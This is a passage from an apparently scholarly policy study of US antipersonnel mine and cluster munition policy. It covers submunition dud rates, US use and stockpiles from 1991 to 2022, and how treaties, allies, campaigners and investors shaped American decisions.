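| Dud rate | Origin of the rate | Duds per shell | Duds from 10,000 shells |
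|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Limit in the export law and the Gates policy | 0.9 | 8,800 |
| 2.35% | Pentagon's upper figure for shells sent to Ukraine, in Congressional Research Service | 2.1 | 20,680 |
| 3% | Pentagon report to Congress, 2004, in Human Rights Watch | 2.6 | 26,400 |
| 14% | Army study, 2000, in Human Rights Watch | 12.3 | 123,200 |

Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's policy chief, gave the 2.35% figure in July 2023 as a maximum and said that five tests between 1998 and 2020 supported it. He did not say which model of shell he meant, so applying the figure to the M483A1 is an assumption. Even if he was right, the shells could have left more than twice as many duds as the export law permits.

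The Pentagon produced both the 3% and 14% figures for the M483A1 family, only four years apart. Human Rights Watch could not establish why the official estimate had fallen so far. Mine clearance specialists have often reported dud rates of 10% to 30% for cluster munitions in general. At those rates, 10,000 shells would leave between 88,000 and 264,000 duds.

### Why tests and battlefields disagree

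Most of these submunitions explode on impact, so the fuze needs a hard enough blow from the right direction. Soft or muddy ground cushions the fall, and branches and undergrowth catch submunitions before they land. Others are damaged as they leave the shell, or hit the ground at a bad angle. Failures also depend on air temperature and the range and speed of the shell, and are more likely when the munitions are old or poorly stored. Since a single rocket may carry several hundred submunitions, manufacturers have had to use very cheap fuzes.

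The Defense Science Board found that the US military services normally tested stored munitions in ideal conditions, "such as on desert hardpan soil", where a fuze is most likely to work. It said reported failure rates for the existing stock were as high as 10%, and thought sand or snow could make them considerably higher.

The board was just as critical of the figures from outside the Pentagon. It considered their methods unscientific and biased by location, because a few duds in a town can make a reliable weapon look bad while many duds in a desert go unnoticed. To calculate a dud rate, a clearance team also has to estimate how many submunitions fell. American forces could have supplied that number, but in 2005 the board found that they had no systematic way to measure failures in combat. The true rate for the M483A1 in war is therefore unknown, but it is probably well above the test figure,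 since almost every difference between a battlefield and a hardpan range makes a fuze less likely to work.

### The dispute over reliability

Part of the officials' case was that without cluster munitions, gunners would fire massed barrages of ordinary shells and rockets, destroying more buildings and roads. Because one cluster shell covers so much ground, an army also needs fewer guns, aircraft and supply trucks. In some units, these weapons made up as much as half of the artillery support. If better fuzes could remove most of the duds, officials saw no reason to give up those advantages.

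The arithmetic supports part of this argument. A shell with an actual dud rate of 1% would leave 93% fewer duds than one with a 14% rate. Better guidance would reduce duds further, because a force that hits its target sooner fires fewer munitions.

Campaigners rejected the standard because one percent of a very large number of submunitions is still a large number of duds. The Defense Science Board made the same point with a calculation. A single launcher firing its 12 rockets, each with 644 submunitions, leaves 77 duds at 99% reliability. At 95%, which the board considered more realistic, six launchers firing twice leave more than 4,600 duds across three square kilometres. A demining unit of 300 people would need about five years to clear them.

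The second objection was that even a perfect fuze does not protect people in the target area during the attack. Human Rights Watch reported that in Iraq in 2003, American troops would fire six rockets carrying about 4,000 submunitions at a single gun in a civilian neighbourhood, and the submunitions spread over a radius of 0.6 miles. A self-destruct device would not have made that area smaller. The export law's second condition partly addresses this problem, but it binds foreign buyers, not American forces.

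In 2005 Human Rights Watch asked the United States to ban the use of submunitions with dud rates above one percent, as well as the use of unguided ones near populated areas. The next year Israel fired cluster munitions into southern Lebanon, leaving almost a million unexploded submunitions there, and campaigners stepped up their push for a treaty. By July 2008 the Cluster Munition Coalition, which Human Rights Watch co-chaired, had turned against the dud-rate approach. Its *U.S. Out of Step with Allies with Hollow "New" Cluster Bomb Policy* (2008) argued that limiting the failure rate would not prevent unacceptable harm to civilians, and noted that the rate was only a claimed one.

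The officials' argument about alternatives is strongest for an armoured column in open country, where ordinary artillery may need many more shells, but it is weak for towns. Human Rights Watch reported that American field commanders in Iraq asked for a rocket with a single warhead to reduce the danger to civilians and to their own troops. The Defense Science Board's findings show that reliability alone would not have solved the problem of duds, even by the Pentagon's own standard. They do not establish that the military needed cluster munitions, because the board did not examine whether other munitions could do the same work.

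### Why the statute lasted longer than the directives

Gates's limit on use was the strictest of the Pentagon's rules, but it never took effect. Shanahan replaced it 13 months before the deadline, just as later officials replaced the landmine directives.

The export restriction has lasted much longer, through the Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden presidencies. Shanahan could not change it, because only Congress can repeal a statute. Its place in the yearly spending acts may also have helped it survive, since legislators can renew it by copying the wording from the last act, while anyone who wants to remove it has to start a dispute over cluster munitions in a bill that funds much else.

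The law stopped routine sales, but Section 614 allowed a president to override it to arm a country at war. An override leaves the restriction in place for every other transfer and requires the administration to notify Congress. The first one for Ukraine was capped at $122 million. Shanahan's memo, by contrast, removed the limit on American use altogether.

Some in Congress want to end cluster munition transfers regardless of dud rate. In May 2026 Representative Sara Jacobs of California proposed barring the Defense Department from spending any 2027 funds on transfers of cluster munitions. Jacobs's *Amendment to H.R. 8800* (2026) makes no exception for munitions with a low dud rate.

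## What did the United States actually do between 1991 and 2022?

For most of this period, American commanders could use cluster munitions and self-destructing mines almost anywhere. They scattered antipersonnel mines in large numbers only in the 1991 Gulf War. They used cluster munitions heavily in four wars, those in the Gulf, Yugoslavia, Afghanistan and Iraq.

### How American forces used mines

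American forces scattered 117,634 mines in Iraq and Kuwait in 1991, according to GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), which federal auditors compiled from the armed services' records. It lists 27,967 antipersonnel mines, about 24% of the total, and 89,667 anti-vehicle mines. Some later accounts misdescribe the total, including Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States Mine Ban Policy*, which calls all the mines antipersonnel. Aircraft dropped nearly all of the mines in Gator dispensers, many around suspected Scud missile sites, and Marine artillery fired the other 864. All had self-destruct timers. American forces had also brought more than 200,000 persistent antipersonnel mines to the region, but reported using none.

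The true total may be higher. The Army told the auditors that it was unsure whether it had laid two minefields. In a postwar report, it complained that the Air Force had flown more than 35 Gator missions without recording them. A contractor that cleared one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield reported finding 1,977 American mines that had failed to self-destruct. At the Pentagon's claimed failure rate of one in 10,000, the entire war should have left about 12. The contractor's count included 746 anti-vehicle mines of a type fired by artillery, although the Marines said they had fired only 432. Pentagon officials suspected that the contractor had misidentified some of the mines, but they gave the auditors no figures of their own.

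The United States has admitted using one antipersonnel mine since the 1991 Gulf War. In June 2014 a State Department official disclosed the use of "a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002". Human Rights Watch's *New US Landmine Policy* (2014) notes that outsiders had until then believed the last American use was in the Gulf War. The official was describing only confirmed cases, which doesn't rule out others, but Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor lists no other case up to 2022.

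These figures exclude Claymores set off by a soldier. A Claymore is a mine that stands above ground and fires fragments in one direction. With a tripwire it is an antipersonnel mine under the Mine Ban Treaty, but the treaty allows it when an operator watches the target and detonates it by hand. By 2002 the Pentagon had forbidden tripwires on Claymores outside Korea. The Monitor noted reports that American troops used Claymores in Afghanistan in 2009 and 2010, but these reports are evidence of banned use only if the victims triggered the mines. American officials said in June 2022 that the Claymores they had sent to Ukraine were hand-detonated.

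The United States also gave up its standing minefields. Between 1996 and 1999 it cleared the perimeter of its naval base at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba, where it had laid about 50,000 mines starting in 1961. South Korean forces have been responsible for the mines along the border with North Korea since October 1991, so the Korean minefields that Clinton defended in 1997 were no longer American.

### Mine production, exports and stocks

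The Army last bought persistent antipersonnel mines in 1990, when it paid $1.9 million for nearly 80,000. Between 1992 and 1997, according to Human Rights Watch, manufacturers made 450,000 artillery-delivered antipersonnel mines and 13,200 Gator mines for $120 million. They have made none since. When Obama renounced production in 2014, Senator Leahy said the pledge made official what had been "informal fact for a decade and a half". Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor took the United States off its list of producers only after that pledge, according to its *Major Findings* (2014). The Pentagon bought no antipersonnel mines while Trump's 2020 policy was in force. The United States also spent over $2 billion over more than 20 years on systems that could replace antipersonnel mines. One of these, a networked munition called Spider, could originally have let victims set it off, but the Pentagon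 later said an operator would have to fire it.

The United States exported no antipersonnel mines from October 1992 to 2022. Mines it had already sold remained a danger, and deminers in at least 28 countries have reported finding American mines. The American military also kept its own antipersonnel mines abroad. Human Rights Watch's *United States and Antipersonnel Mines 2001* (2001) counted 1.7 million of them in twelve countries, five of which belonged to the Mine Ban Treaty.

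Much of the apparent 70% fall in the US stockpile of antipersonnel mines, from 10.4 million in 2002 to just over three million in 2014, came from reclassifying mines. A 2010 Pentagon document held by Human Rights Watch lists about 3.3 million usable antipersonnel mines and 7.2 million more that were unserviceable, formerly reserved for South Korea or apparently awaiting destruction. The combined 10.5 million is close to the 2002 total, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same types. By 2010, officials had written off most of the mines but had probably destroyed few. The Army began destroying its artillery-delivered mines in December 2004 and planned to finish by June 2018, but Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor could not establish whether it did. American officials still put the stock at about three million in June 2022.

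### How American forces used cluster munitions

In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies dropped 61,000 cluster bombs containing about 20 million submunitions. These made up about a quarter of all the bombs dropped, according to Human Rights Watch's *Prior U.S. Use of Cluster Bombs*. Nobody has published a count of the cluster shells and rockets fired from the ground, but the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Use of cluster bombs* estimates that they released at least another 30 million submunitions. By February 1993, unexploded submunitions had killed 1,600 civilians and injured 2,500. Those from American weapons also killed 22 American service members and injured 58, almost as many American casualties as mines of all kinds caused.

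NATO dropped 1,765 cluster bombs containing about 295,000 submunitions on Yugoslavia during the 1999 Kosovo war. About 1,100 of the bombs were American, 500 British and 165 Dutch. On 7 May, one bomb opened too early and scattered its submunitions over the city of Niš, killing 14 civilians, and President Clinton temporarily suspended American use of cluster bombs. In Afghanistan in 2001 and 2002, the United States dropped 1,228 cluster bombs containing 248,056 submunitions, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition. Human Rights Watch puts the number of bombs at 1,233.

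Cluster munition use then rose sharply in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. US Central Command reported using 10,782 cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch's *Coalition Conduct in the Ground War* estimates that they held between 1.7 and 2 million submunitions, roughly seven or eight times as many as in Afghanistan. The Air Force dropped only about 1,206 of the munitions, so most of the rest were probably Army rockets and artillery shells. Local elders said that an attack on 31 March killed 38 civilians and injured 156 in one neighbourhood of the city of al-Hilla.

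Central Command did not divide its total by weapon or service, so Human Rights Watch's researchers had to use individual units' reports, a military list of duds and their own visits to the places hit to work out what ground forces had fired. The American total is official, but the account of what the weapons did to civilians comes largely from this fieldwork.

In answer to a freedom of information request from the Mennonite Central Committee, a church relief organisation, the US Air Force said it had dropped 63 cluster bombs in Iraq between 1 May 2003 and 1 August 2006. They held 12,726 submunitions, according to The Nation's *The Secret Air War in Iraq*. The regional air command told the magazine that it had used no cluster bombs in 2006, but would not confirm this for the months up to August. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States Cluster Munition Ban Policy* (2022) dates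 the last American use in Iraq to the invasion, which is slightly too early.

### The strike in Yemen

The only later recorded use of cluster munitions was on 17 December 2009, when at least five Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an alleged al-Qaeda training camp at al-Ma'jalah in southern Yemen. Each missile carried 166 submunitions, so together they scattered at least 830. The strike killed 55 people, including 14 women and 21 children.

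The United States has neither publicly acknowledged nor denied the attack. The evidence against it comes from photographs of the wreckage, which Amnesty International published in June 2010, and from a leaked American diplomatic cable. The photographs show a submunition and a part that only this version of the Tomahawk contains. The cable, written four days after the strike, acknowledged an American role and reported a Yemeni minister's suggestion that any American fragments could be explained away as equipment Yemen had bought. Together, the photographs and the cable leave little doubt that the United States fired the missiles. In 1999, by contrast, American and British forces acknowledged using cluster bombs while the campaign over Yugoslavia was still under way, as Human Rights Watch reported in *Ticking Time Bombs*.

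Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor found no further American use up to 2022. The Air Force said in 2016 that it had used no cluster munitions in its air campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq, Libya and Syria.

### Cluster munition production, exports and stocks

The Pentagon last budgeted for new cluster munitions in 2007. After that, American companies made them only for foreign buyers. Textron, the last manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, citing fewer orders and a "political environment" that made sales approvals hard to get. The Army still bought some shells with submunitions that the Convention on Cluster Munitions allows. Between 2019 and 2021 it ordered 3,676 Swedish BONUS shells, which carry two target-seeking submunitions each, for $209 million.

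Over the decades, the United States had supplied hundreds of thousands of cluster munitions to at least 30 countries. By 2011, only the CBU-105 met the export law's one percent limit, according to the Pentagon agency that handles arms sales. Between 2008 and 2015, the government notified Congress of plans to sell nearly 2,700 of these bombs. Of these, 1,704 were for Saudi Arabia, 510 for India and 369 for South Korea, with smaller numbers for Taiwan, Oman and Singapore. The United Arab Emirates had already signed a contract in 2007.

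American forces had stopped using cluster munitions, but the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen was using CBU-105 cluster bombs sold by the United States, with American logistical support. Human Rights Watch documented six of these attacks in 2015 and 2016. In at least three, it found that submunitions had failed at more than the rate the law allowed. The Pentagon then admitted that its 2012 agreement with Saudi Arabia had left out the law's condition that the bombs not be used in areas where civilians normally live. The Obama administration suspended cluster munition transfers to Saudi Arabia in May 2016.

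The American stockpile fell from 8.9 million cluster munitions in 1994 to 5.5 million in 2004, though the later figure apparently leaves out weapons stored abroad. The Pentagon has published no detailed count since. A budget document from March 2019 listed about 94,000 tons awaiting destruction and another 203,000 tons in the United States that were not in the disposal account. The American military withdrew its cluster munitions from Norway in 2010, and Britain said that year that none remained on its territory. Most public information about the stocks in other countries comes from leaked cables. One from November 2008 listed Italy, Spain and Qatar as storage sites.

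### The two weapons on one timeline

| Year | Treaties | Antipersonnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | | 27,967 used in Iraq and Kuwait | Coalition drops 61,000 bombs and fires an unknown number of shells and rockets |
| 1992 | | Exports end | |
| 1995 | | | NATO aircraft drop two bombs in Bosnia |
| 1997 | Mine Ban Treaty opens for signature | Production ends | |
| 1999 | Mine Ban Treaty takes effect | Guantánamo clearance ends | About 1,100 American bombs in Yugoslavia |
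| 2001–02 | | One used in Afghanistan | About 1,230 bombs in Afghanistan |
| 2003 | | | 10,782 munitions in the invasion of Iraq |
| 2003–06 | | | 63 more bombs in Iraq |
| 2007 | Oslo Process begins | | Last American budget for new ones |
| 2008 | Convention on Cluster Munitions opens for signature | | |
| 2009 | | | At least five missiles in Yemen |
| 2010 | Convention on Cluster Munitions takes effect | | Stocks leave Norway |
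| 2014 | | Obama renounces production | |
| 2015–16 | | | Last notified sale; last manufacturer stops |
| 2022 | | About three million in stock | |

American forces used cluster munitions in three wars after the Mine Ban Treaty was signed in 1997, most heavily in 2003, when the treaty had been in force for four years. Whatever disapproval there was of mines did not yet extend to cluster munitions, which leave similar dangers behind. But American use had nearly stopped before governments signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions in December 2008. The Air Force's last reported cluster bombs fell in Iraq no later than August 2006, though the strike in Yemen came a year after the signing.

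Large-scale use of antipersonnel mines also ended before the treaty banning them, in this case by six years. These dates rule out the explanation that each treaty made the United States stop, but they do not show whether the earlier campaigns mattered or whether the treaties helped keep use low afterwards.

### Paying for clearance

While it stayed outside both treaties, the United States became the world's largest funder of mine clearance. The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Caitlin Hayden on U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Policy* (2014) put American aid since 1993 at more than $2.3 billion, in over 90 countries. This total averages about $110 million a year and covers "conventional weapons destruction", a wider category than mine clearance. By 2014, a separate American fund named after Senator Leahy had provided artificial limbs, other devices and rehabilitation to more than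 250,000 disabled people in 35 countries.

Administrations have presented this spending as part of the same humanitarian effort as their limits on mines, as Biden's did in the White House's *Changes to U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Policy* (2022). But the aid is separate from those limits. It began before the Mine Ban Treaty existed, and paying to remove mines does not commit a government to stop using them. Clearance also did not follow every American strike. At al-Ma'jalah in Yemen, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, nobody removed the unexploded submunitions, which killed four more civilians and wounded 13. In the most recent case it lists, in January 2012, a boy brought a submunition home and it exploded, killing his father and wounding the boy and his two brothers.

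## How did treaties the United States had not joined reach its decisions?

American use of both weapons had nearly stopped before the treaties existed, but outside disapproval could still influence Washington in four ways. Campaigners could work through Congress, allies could apply their own laws to joint operations and bases, investors and customers could press manufacturers, and other governments could embarrass American diplomats. A good deal of this pressure came from Americans, whereas under the boomerang pattern most of it would have come from abroad.

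### Campaigners and Congress

Bobby Muller, a former Marine officer paralysed by a bullet in Vietnam, led the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation (VVAF), which opened a clinic in Cambodia in 1991 to fit artificial limbs. Late that year VVAF and Medico International, a German aid group, agreed to campaign for a ban on antipersonnel mines, and they hired the activist Jody Williams to organise the campaign. In October 1992 the two groups and four other organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, and three of the six founders were American.

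VVAF had also worked with Senator Leahy's office on the export moratorium, which became law that same month. The campaigners won a law at home first and then promoted it abroad, whereas in Keck and Sikkink's model campaigners go abroad because their own government will not listen. In December 1993 the UN General Assembly adopted an American proposal asking all states to stop exporting the antipersonnel mines most dangerous to civilians. France had already announced its own moratorium.

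The political scientist Richard Price identified four techniques that activists used in *Reversing the Gun Sights*, his 1998 article on the landmine campaign. They publicised the injuries, which turned a technical military matter into a humanitarian one. They built networks across borders, and they linked the new rule to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks and to the revulsion against chemical weapons. They also demanded that governments justify their mines in public, so armies now had to show why they needed a weapon they had long taken for granted.

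VVAF pressed Clinton for a ban in the spring of 1996. American troops had deployed to Bosnia a few months earlier, and commanders worried publicly about the thousands of mines under the frozen ground. The deployment helped move the debate from defence specialists to the general public, according to *Influence and Outcome*, a thesis on American mine policy. On 3 April, VVAF bought a full page in the *New York Times* for an open letter to the president from 15 retired commanders. They included Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led coalition forces in the Gulf War, David Jones, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and James Hollingsworth, who had commanded troops in Korea. The commanders told Clinton that a ban would be militarily responsible as well as humane.

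The letter made it harder to dismiss the campaign as the work of people ignorant of war, and Hollingsworth's signature was awkward for anyone who cited Korea to defend mines. But Clinton's directive six weeks later kept the Korean exception and the self-destructing mines. Serving officers had more influence than retired ones. In June 1997 Leahy and Senator Chuck Hagel, a Republican who had been wounded by a mine in Vietnam, introduced a bill to stop new American deployments of antipersonnel mines from 2000. More than half the Senate sponsored it. In July the Joint Chiefs and the combatant commanders sent Congress a joint letter opposing the bill, and it did not pass.

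In *Entrapping Gulliver* (2020), Adam Bower describes a slower process he calls rhetorical entrapment. An official who wants to appear humane makes a claim about the harm mines do. Campaigners and sympathetic politicians compare the claim with what the government is doing, and the official makes a small concession to quiet them without endorsing the treaty. The next round of argument starts from that concession. Bower argues that over 25 years these exchanges set off a search for alternative technologies and changed doctrine, tactics and procurement, until the United States had in effect abandoned antipersonnel mines.

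The account fits Clinton well, who moved from calling for eventual elimination to setting a conditional date for joining. It even partly fits Bush, who rejected the treaty but accepted the campaigners' point about mines that outlast a war. It fits Trump badly, because he cancelled Obama's limits in January 2020, the year Bower's article appeared, and the earlier promises did little to stop him. Officials can evidently escape this kind of trap when a new president feels no obligation to keep his predecessor's promises.

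Bower credits both campaigners across borders and political elites at home, so his argument doesn't settle which mattered more. The foreign campaign produced the treaty, which gave critics a fixed standard for judging American policy. Leahy had powers that no foreign government had, such as writing conditions into spending bills. On mines, the domestic side seems to have been stronger until 1997, and it had won the moratorium before any ban treaty existed.

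### Joint operations and Article 21

The second route was through the legal limits on what allies could do. Both treaties forbid members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaties prohibit. The United States usually fights alongside allies and bases forces on their territory, and American officials expected at least 20 of its 25 NATO allies to sign the Convention on Cluster Munitions. An allied officer who planned a strike with banned weapons, refuelled an aircraft carrying them or guarded a depot that held them might be giving help that the treaties forbid. The United States would have to change its plans or persuade the allies that their law permitted the help.

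The United States first tried persuasion, working through a "like-minded" group of allies in the Oslo Process, which it had not joined itself. In the spring of 2008, its embassy in Berlin pressed German officials to have the group seek the removal of paragraphs 1(b) and 1(c) from the draft cluster munition treaty (US Embassy Berlin 2008). In the adopted text, those paragraphs ban making, stockpiling and transferring cluster munitions, and assisting others in banned activities. Removing them would have left little more than a ban on use. The head of the German foreign ministry's conventional arms control office replied that Germany's views were clear and expressed consternation that the United States had no position of its own.

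Australia was more receptive. The US Embassy Canberra's *Australia Responds to German Obstinacy on Cluster Munitions Negotiations* (2008) records that an Australian official shared US diplomats' frustration with Germany. She said the group wanted to take only two proposals on joint operations to Dublin.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions kept its prohibitions, but US allies obtained Article 21, which lets members take part in joint military operations with states outside the treaty. Under its fourth paragraph, members still may not make, stockpile, transfer or use cluster munitions, or expressly request their use when the choice of munitions is exclusively their own. The second paragraph requires members to discourage other states from using them. The United States had refused even to observe the negotiations, but it got much of what it wanted from them because its allies needed to keep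 working with it.

American officials were not confident that Article 21 would keep allies in joint operations. The US State Department's *Demarche to Norway Regarding Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), a leaked cable sent a week before the signing ceremony, told diplomats in Oslo to seek confirmation that Norway would read the article broadly. The department thought senior Norwegians probably agreed with campaigners that the treaty would stigmatise cluster munitions and so constrain states outside it. It worried that Norway might publicly refuse to join operations in which others might use the weapons, even though Article 21 permitted it to take part. Other allies might then have to do the same or face criticism at home.

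The cable is unusually direct evidence about the mechanism. The officials feared that allied voters would make allied governments harder to work with, and they expressed no shame about the weapon. Their fear is close to what the boomerang pattern predicts, but they responded by lobbying the allies, and the cable contains no proposal to change what American forces could use.

The United States also failed to stop Afghanistan from signing, according to another leaked cable cited by the Cluster Munition Coalition (2010). Later that December, American diplomats told the Afghan government that they read Article 21 of the treaty as allowing the transit, storage and even use of cluster munitions on a member's territory. If every member had agreed, the treaty would have barely restricted American forces working with them.

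By September 2011 at least 17 members and signatories of the Convention on Cluster Munitions had rejected the idea that its Article 21 excuses assistance with banned acts, according to The Monitor's *Interoperability and the Prohibition on Assistance* (2011). Eight took more ambiguous positions. Australia, Canada and Britain disagreed with the strict view that such assistance remains banned. Australian officials said their personnel could help to plan an operation involving a cluster attack, or provide intelligence and logistics for it. British ministers said their troops could facilitate operations in which a partner might use cluster munitions, but could not request their use when the choice of weapon was Britain's alone. Earl Turcotte, who had led Canada's negotiators, resigned over his government's interpretation, which he thought would let Canada "aid and abet" further use.

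Allies draw the line between assisting and cooperating in different places. A Dutch government promised to urge partners not to use cluster munitions and to attach national restrictions where the rules of a joint operation allowed them. A senior Japanese official apparently told the United States that the two countries could continue operations involving American-owned cluster munitions. American planners have to keep track of these differences, but when an ally is barred from a task, they can often give it to someone else.

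### American stocks in Norway and Britain

The laws of allied countries had their clearest effect on weapons storage. The United States kept cluster munitions in Norwegian caves as part of a Marine Corps equipment reserve. In November 2008, the State Department's drafters believed that leading figures in Norway's foreign ministry did not know about them. They asked the embassy not to raise the subject and to keep any discussion between the two militaries, because publicity might affect other countries where American cluster munitions were stored. The embassy was already working on a plan to remove or dismantle the weapons, which were old, few and "not of vital importance" to American operations. The munitions left Norway in 2010.

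Here the treaty made storage inconvenient before Norway had asked for anything. It's also an easy case, because the weapons mattered little to the force that owned them.

Britain had fired M85 submunitions in Iraq in 2003, and it entered the Oslo Process hoping to keep them because they had self-destruct devices. The political scientist Margarita Petrova explained its later reversal in *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement* (2016). British ministers had defended the M85 as reliable, so campaigners tested that claim. A field study led by Norwegian People's Aid examined M85 strikes in southern Lebanon and put the failure rate at about 10%, so ministers could no longer use reliability to justify keeping the weapon. Campaigners and friendly governments also offered Britain credit for leading the world to a strong treaty. During the Dublin conference, Prime Minister Gordon Brown overruled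 his defence ministry and gave up Britain's remaining cluster munitions.

The reward was not available to the United States, which had not attended the Dublin negotiations. American officials had also based their case on reliability, but they responded to evidence of failure by promising better fuzes. Britain's reversal still affected them, because Britain now wanted American stocks off its territory too. Members of the German parliament, in questions to the federal government (Bundesregierung, 2024), later cited a leaked cable in which Britain asked for the stocks to be removed by 2013 instead of 2018. The stocks in Britain were gone by the end of 2010.

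This is the closest the record comes to a complete boomerang, in which campaigners persuaded a foreign government and that government then had American weapons moved. Britain still allowed the United States some flexibility. In May 2009 British and American officials discussed temporary exceptions for particular missions, and cluster munitions aboard American ships at Diego Garcia, a British island in the Indian Ocean, were treated separately. According to a leaked American cable about the talks, a British official suggested that the two governments settle the exceptions after Parliament had dealt with ratification, so as not to complicate the debate. When the cable became public, the Cluster Munition Coalition demanded strict parliamentary scrutiny of any exception that appeared to conflict with British law.

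### Cluster shells for Ukraine through Germany

German law seemed at least as strict. Parliament had made it a crime to import, export or carry cluster munitions through the country, and the armed forces had finished destroying their own stock in 2015. But Germany never took a clear public position on foreign stocks, according to The Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*. Opposition members of parliament cited leaked cables suggesting that German officials had told the United States in 2008 that it could keep storing and moving cluster munitions in Germany. The government would not confirm or deny this because it does not comment on confidential talks.

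In July 2023, when the United States announced its first cluster shells for Ukraine, Foreign Minister Annalena Baerbock said Germany opposed sending them. President Frank-Walter Steinmeier, who had signed the convention for Germany as foreign minister, agreed with that position but said Germany could not stand in the way of the United States (Ukrainska Pravda, *Germany cannot prevent US from sending cluster munitions to Ukraine*, 2023). A government spokesman said Ukraine was using the munitions to protect its own people and liberate its own territory (Ukrainska Pravda, *It's about liberating its territories*, 2023).

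Neither Baerbock nor Steinmeier mentioned that some of the shells were probably already in Germany. In July 2024 the US Army confirmed to the broadcaster ARD that it stored two types of cluster shell, the M864 and the M483A1, at its depot in Miesau, south-west Germany. ARD reported that such shells had gone from there to Ukraine through Poland, which has not joined the convention. Asked about the report, a Pentagon spokesman did not deny the shipments and said that all American movements of munitions followed the relevant agreements and laws (Human Rights Watch 2024).

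How much the German government knew is disputed. Six days before the broadcast, it told parliament that it had no knowledge of its own about American cluster munitions in the country. Defence Minister Boris Pistorius gave ARD a similar answer. But according to *US military stockpiles cluster munitions in Germany* (2024), the US Army said that it coordinated all munitions movements with a German military transport office and that German forces received papers on what the shipments contained.

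The government's answer to parliament suggests one way both accounts could be true. In 2023, American forces applied to the German armed forces for 4,053 road movements, and the German office did not collect details of dangerous cargo. That year the government also issued 308 permits for military flights carrying dangerous goods to Ukraine, but it kept no separate record of what those goods were. Officials who had never asked for the names of the munitions could truthfully say they did not know them, though someone in the chain may have known.

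It is less clear whether Germany broke the convention. The German government stressed that the treaty binds only its members. The agreement governing American forces in Germany also appears to treat their munitions as outside German jurisdiction and control, as Human Rights Watch acknowledged. But at least 35 members regard transit and foreign stockpiling as prohibited, and knowingly letting the shells pass looks much like assistance. Article 21 also required Germany to discourage the United States from using them. The German government said only that the United States knew of Germany's obligations, and would not say whether it had asked for the weapons to be removed.

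Allied law did not stop the transfer. Norway and Britain had got American cluster munitions removed from their territory, but at a time when the United States had little use for them. In 2023 it urgently wanted the shells for Ukraine, which Germany was also arming. A host government has to be willing to enforce its law against a powerful ally, and Germany chose not to investigate closely. In August 2026 the Left Party was still pressing for an answer. Becker, Akbulut and colleagues (2026), in *Produktion und Export von Landminen sowie Fragen im Zusammenhang mit Streumunition*, asked what the government had done since July 2024 to check the reports, and how it could keep Germany from becoming a supply hub for banned weapons.

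### Investors and manufacturers

Campaigners could also put pressure on manufacturers. In 1997 Human Rights Watch named 47 American firms that had helped to make antipersonnel mines or their parts, and 17 of them, including Motorola, agreed to give up the work. American production ended that year anyway, so the firms lost little by agreeing, but their promises would have made production somewhat harder to restart.

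Foreign investors played a larger part with cluster munitions. Belgium banned investment in companies that made them in 2007, and several other countries followed. Norway's government pension fund, one of the world's largest investors, excluded Textron, the maker of the CBU-105 bomb, at the end of 2008. The aim was for enough funds to refuse to hold a company's shares or lend to it that capital would become more expensive and the board would have a reason to drop the product.

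This financial pressure appears to have been weak. In June 2016 the Dutch peace organisation PAX still counted 158 financial institutions with about $28 billion invested in seven cluster munition producers. Most of the institutions were based in countries that had not joined the convention, but some members had not banned such investments either. Germany's legislation, for example, contains no explicit ban. Textron kept making the bomb for nearly eight years after Norway's fund excluded the company.

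Access to customers changed in 2016 for Textron, which depended on foreign sales, above all to Saudi Arabia. Human Rights Watch's findings in Yemen mattered in Washington because they bore directly on the export law's conditions. In June, after the Obama administration had suspended cluster munition transfers to Saudi Arabia, the House of Representatives voted 216 to 204 against banning them by law.

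When Textron announced on 30 August that it would end production, it blamed falling orders and the political difficulty of getting foreign sales approved by both the executive branch and Congress. It did not concede any fault in the bomb, which it had long defended as reliable, and it did not cite the investment exclusions.

Textron's explanation does not make clear what the politics were about. Anger at the Saudi air war may have mattered as much as the stigma attached to cluster munitions. But the administration kept supplying Saudi Arabia with other bombs that summer, so the suspension was at least partly about cluster munitions themselves. The evidence of harm came from Yemen, while the pressure that closed the market came mostly through an American organisation, an American statute and Congress. Foreign divestment may have made the product less attractive to keep, though nothing in the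 company's account suggests it was decisive.

### Votes, meetings and public criticism

Governments can also make it uncomfortable to stay outside a treaty. Bower argues in his article *Norms Without the Great Powers* that treaties are part of a wider social system that puts pressure on members and non-members alike. In his view, the Mine Ban Treaty created a new standard of behaviour that changed how military powers outside it acted, including the United States. Such a standard becomes visible at yearly votes and conferences, because each government has to explain its position again.

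The United States helped create the standard against antipersonnel mines that it later failed to meet. In December 1996 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution urging states to conclude a ban on the mines as soon as possible, which passed by 156 votes to none. Once the treaty existed, the United States abstained on the yearly resolutions supporting it. Abstaining was a modest concession, since it let the United States avoid open opposition without committing to anything.

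Treaty conferences have had a more visible effect on U.S. decisions. In November 2009, days before a review conference of the Mine Ban Treaty in Cartagena, Colombia, a State Department spokesman said the Obama administration had finished reviewing its landmine policy and would not join. Senator Patrick Leahy and campaigners protested, and the department said the next day that the review was still under way. The United States then sent observers to Cartagena, its first attendance at a formal meeting of the treaty's members. In May 2010, 68 senators wrote to Obama in support of joining, one more than the Constitution requires for consent to a treaty.

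The conference gave American officials a deadline for announcing something, but the criticism that made them retract their announcement came largely from within the United States. In 2014, the administration likewise chose the next review conference, in Mozambique, to announce its new limits. The conferences influenced when the government spoke and perhaps how generous it sounded, but they did not get the United States to join, and Obama never sent the treaty to the Senate despite the 68 signatures.

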